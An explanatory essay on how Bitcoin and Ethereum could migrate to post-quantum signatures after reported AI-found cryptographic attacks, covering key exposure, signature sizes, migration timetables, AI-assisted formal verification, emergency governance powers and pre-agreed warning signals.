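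Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, claimed that AI had found a faster way for ordinary computers to break the signatures that blockchains use, but he called his details "speculative best guesses". The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026) reproduces his message. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

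There may still be an unpublished discovery. Robinson reports in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. Anthropic's papers were already public by then. But his remark doesn't indicate whether the discovery concerns blockchains. The agencies' reference to several companies isn't much of a clue either, since CIRG mentions separate attacks on lattices that build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

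Bitcoin fell by about 12 percent on 3 December. The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) reports that Binji Pande of Ethlabs, a group of Ethereum researchers, called the companies' statement a "big comms failure" and said such secrecy could never happen on Ethereum, where everything happens publicly. That claim is too strong, because in 2020 the developers of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum client, fixed a serious flaw without announcing it. That November, computers still running older versions, including some at Infura, a company many applications relied on, briefly split from the rest of the network. Disclosing a danger lets users judge it for themselves, but developers sometimes have to wait until a repair is ready.

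### Why signatures are exposed

A blockchain account has a private key, which its owner uses to sign payments, and a public key, which everyone else uses to check the signatures. The software calculates the public key from the private one using elliptic curves. Calculating the private key from the public one is extremely hard for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could do it. Anyone who recovered the private key could spend the account's money, and no bank could reverse the payment.

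Most Bitcoin addresses contain only a fingerprint of the public key, so outsiders don't see the key until the owner first spends from the address. Any money kept at the address after that is exposed. Some early coins and all Taproot addresses show a public key from the start. An Ethereum account reveals its key with its first outgoing payment. Ethereum also has to replace the signatures depositors use to agree on the ledger.

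A better algorithm could threaten these signatures even without a quantum computer. The best known attack using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and Drake guessed that AI might have reduced this to about 2⁸⁵. The machine that needed 100 billion years to guess a 128-bit key would then finish the attack in less than a week. Building such a machine would be hugely expensive, so Drake expects thieves to target the largest holders first.

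Encrypted messages are at risk even before an attack exists, because a spy can store them today and read them later. Signatures are at risk only once an attack is possible, so a network that replaces them even a day before then loses nothing. If it replaces them a day too late, it could lose a great deal.

### What a migration involves

Developers have to choose a new signature method, add it to the network's rules and update wallets, exchanges and hardware. The choice affects how many transactions the network can handle. A Taproot signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest signatures under two American standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, take 2,420 and 7,856 bytes. A simple Bitcoin payment signed with SLH-DSA would take up about 14 times as much block space as it does now.

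Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin developer, thinks the network will probably settle on SLH-DSA or SHRINCS, a related method whose signatures can be much smaller. Both rely on hash functions, which produce fingerprints of data, rather than on lattices, so Anthropic's attack doesn't affect them. One small benefit of Bitcoin's slowness is that the network had not yet committed to lattices when the results came out.

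Holders then have to move their coins. Suppose Bitcoin's users hold 170 million separate amounts and the network can move 2 million a day if it does nothing else. Moving them all would take 85 days, or nearly six months if half the capacity went to ordinary payments. No one can move coins whose owners have died or lost their keys.

A draft proposal called BIP-361 would gradually stop the Bitcoin network from accepting old signatures, making any coins still protected by them unspendable. Otherwise, whoever breaks the keys first could take those coins. Almost everybody benefits from a new signature method, so agreement on adding one may come quickly. But disabling the old one would take money from people who missed the deadline, and would break the promise that nobody can change Bitcoin's rules on them.

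Drake recommended a stopgap for the largest holders that needs no agreement. He said exchanges and other custodians should move coins to fresh addresses, keep their public keys hidden and use a new address after each payment. He suggested finishing within 8 to 12 weeks, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. He told people with less than $10 million to do nothing for now and watch out for scams. But even with the stopgap, a payment reveals the key while it waits to enter a block, and a fast enough attacker could use that time to steal the money.

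### The timetables

In November, before the government's warning, Ethlabs proposed a 2027 deadline for Ethereum. The Ethereum Foundation plans to review its own timeline in January. Nine Bitcoin developers, speaking only for themselves, promised draft proposals by the end of January, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Push Gets January Target*. They said they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. The federal dates come from MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

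| Who | Date | What should be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin developers | January 2027 | Draft proposals, with no activation date |
| Ethlabs | 2027 | Ethereum's transition (proposal) |
| Justin Drake | December 2028 | Ethereum's transition (proposal) |
| Ethereum Foundation | December 2029 | Ethereum's transition (internal deadline) |
| Google | 2029 | The company's own transition |
| US federal agencies | End of 2030 | Key exchange in the most important systems |
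| US federal agencies | End of 2031 | Signatures in the most important systems |
| US federal agencies | 2035 | Remaining systems |

Bitcoin could activate a new signature method in about September 2028 if the January drafts move as fast as SegWit's did, or in July 2029 at Taproot's pace. If adoption then took as long as it did for SegWit, about half of Bitcoin's transactions would use the new signatures by 2030 or 2031. The activation dates are a best case. Another draft, BIP-360, which would add a new type of Bitcoin address, has had a number since December 2024 and still has no activation date.

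These dates aren't much later than those of large organisations with someone in charge. Companies move very fast when they control both ends of a connection. Apple added post-quantum encryption to iMessage through a software update in March 2024, and Google turned it on by default in Chrome that spring. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. But these updates changed only how two machines agree on an encryption key, and a machine that lacks the new method can fall back on the old one.

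Companies, too, need longer to change signatures and built-in hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that some devices can't change the signatures that protect their basic software. Their owners may have to buy new ones. Google has promoted the post-quantum transition since 2015 and doesn't expect to finish its own until 2029. A company's main advantage is that its executives can enforce a deadline, whereas the Ethereum Foundation can only persuade people to accept one.

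Ethereum changed its priorities quickly. On 3 December, the day after the government's statement, Ethlabs withdrew FOCIL, a feature already scheduled for the next upgrade, to free developers for post-quantum work. FOCIL, which Julian Ma had worked on for a year, would have protected against censorship by making it harder to keep particular transactions off the ledger. Ethereum postponed that protection to gain speed.

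The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and only the Ethlabs deadline falls in that year. If the forecast is right, the other deadlines would give such a researcher a year or more to try to break the signatures Ethereum depends on.

### Can AI do the checking?

In September 2026 Buterin argued that AI can help verify whole software systems. If he is right, the checking stage could become faster and more reliable. Until now the main obstacle has been labour. At the seL4 project's rate of about 500 lines per person-year, proving a 300,000-line Ethereum client correct would take 600 person-years. If AI did 99 percent of the work, six person-years of human work would remain.

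A small, well-understood program can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. This makes writing proofs a much safer job for AI than reviewing code. Proofs also seem to prevent bugs. In 2011 researchers tested C compilers, which turn programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler whose core had been proved correct, they found bugs only in the parts that nobody had proved.

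Whole systems are harder to verify because more of their parts can fall outside the proof. In 2017 researchers found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the code around the proven parts. A team verifying the contract that would hold Ethereum's proof-of-stake deposits checked the compiled instructions as well as the original code, and found several bugs in the compiler. AI could write many more such proofs, but people would still have to get the specifications right.

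Proofs also can't establish that breaking a signature is hard. A perfectly verified program for elliptic-curve signatures would be useless if someone found a fast way to recover private keys. Conversely, Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a formally verified mathematical result doesn't necessarily have the security consequences people attribute to it, as the reaction to Anthropic's papers showed.

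So AI could soon remove many months of checking, and perhaps some arguments about whether a change is safe, but people would still have to decide whether to freeze a dead person's bitcoins.

### A frozen core with replaceable parts

Buterin's plan to freeze Ethereum's bottom layer while people build quickly above it works well for most new features. It doesn't help if the bottom layer accepts only one kind of signature and that kind fails. CIRG, the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre all recommend systems with replaceable cryptography, which is almost the opposite of freezing the bottom layer.

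A project could instead freeze the way accounts connect to signature methods and let users choose the methods. A proposed Ethereum transaction type, EIP-8141, would let accounts do this. A user could require both an old signature and a new one, so a thief would have to break both. Users could then respond to a newly discovered weakness without waiting for the whole network to agree on another upgrade. But they could also choose a bad method, and the network would still need a common rule for the signatures that keep the ledger consistent.

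Making changes in upper layers also gives power to whoever controls those layers. Many of the networks built on Ethereum have a company or council that can change their code. In 2023, for instance, Arbitrum set up a 12-member council, any nine of whom could change its code immediately in an emergency. This made urgent changes faster, but users had to trust council members, whom a government could pressure or a thief could deceive.

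### Emergency powers that expire

Projects can limit such powers in advance. For example, users might install software that lets seven of ten named people pause the network for up to three days. That power would expire on a fixed date unless users installed new software to extend it.

An expiry date limits how long a group has power but doesn't limit the damage it can do in that time. Ten people who can rewrite the rules could take everyone's money in an hour, so the power to pause is much safer than the power to change code. Even a pause would stop people from paying rent or moving money out of danger. The group might also persuade users to keep renewing its power. Egypt's state of emergency lasted from 1981 to 2012 through repeated renewals.

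Bitcoin's developers have already given up one central power. A few people once held a key that let them send warnings to every copy of the software. The developers retired the system in 2016, partly because they weren't sure who had the key.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

In a July 2026 proposal for AI policy, Buterin suggested that people agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a change of pace. A blockchain could do the same for its cryptography. For example, it could lock $10 million behind a deliberately weakened key and stop accepting old signatures if anyone took the money.

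Someone claiming the prize is a public signal that no committee has to interpret, but an attacker might leave the prize alone. If exposed accounts held $1 billion, a thief who expected that taking the prize would set off the alarm would take it only if he thought he had less than a 1 percent chance of successfully robbing the accounts. The signal is more useful if many people could make the discovery and honest researchers are likely to claim the prize first.

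Using an official warning instead would give control to whoever issues it. If Bitcoin had agreed to change its rules whenever the NSA reported a threat to current cryptography, the 2 December statement might have triggered the change, even though it named no method and described no immediate danger. A panel of cryptographers could judge the evidence better, but the network would then depend on the panel.

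Ethereum has tried an automatic deadline before. From 2015 its software contained a "difficulty bomb", which would gradually make mining so slow that people would have to upgrade. It was meant to push the community towards proof of stake, but developers postponed it six times. The delays were sensible, since proof of stake wasn't ready, but they show that an automatic deadline can't speed up unfinished work.

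Ethereum and Bitcoin could therefore write and test the new signature software now, and agree on what would activate it early. Bitcoin's users could also decide what should happen to coins that their owners don't move in time. They would find it easier to agree on a fair rule before they knew whose coins it would freeze.
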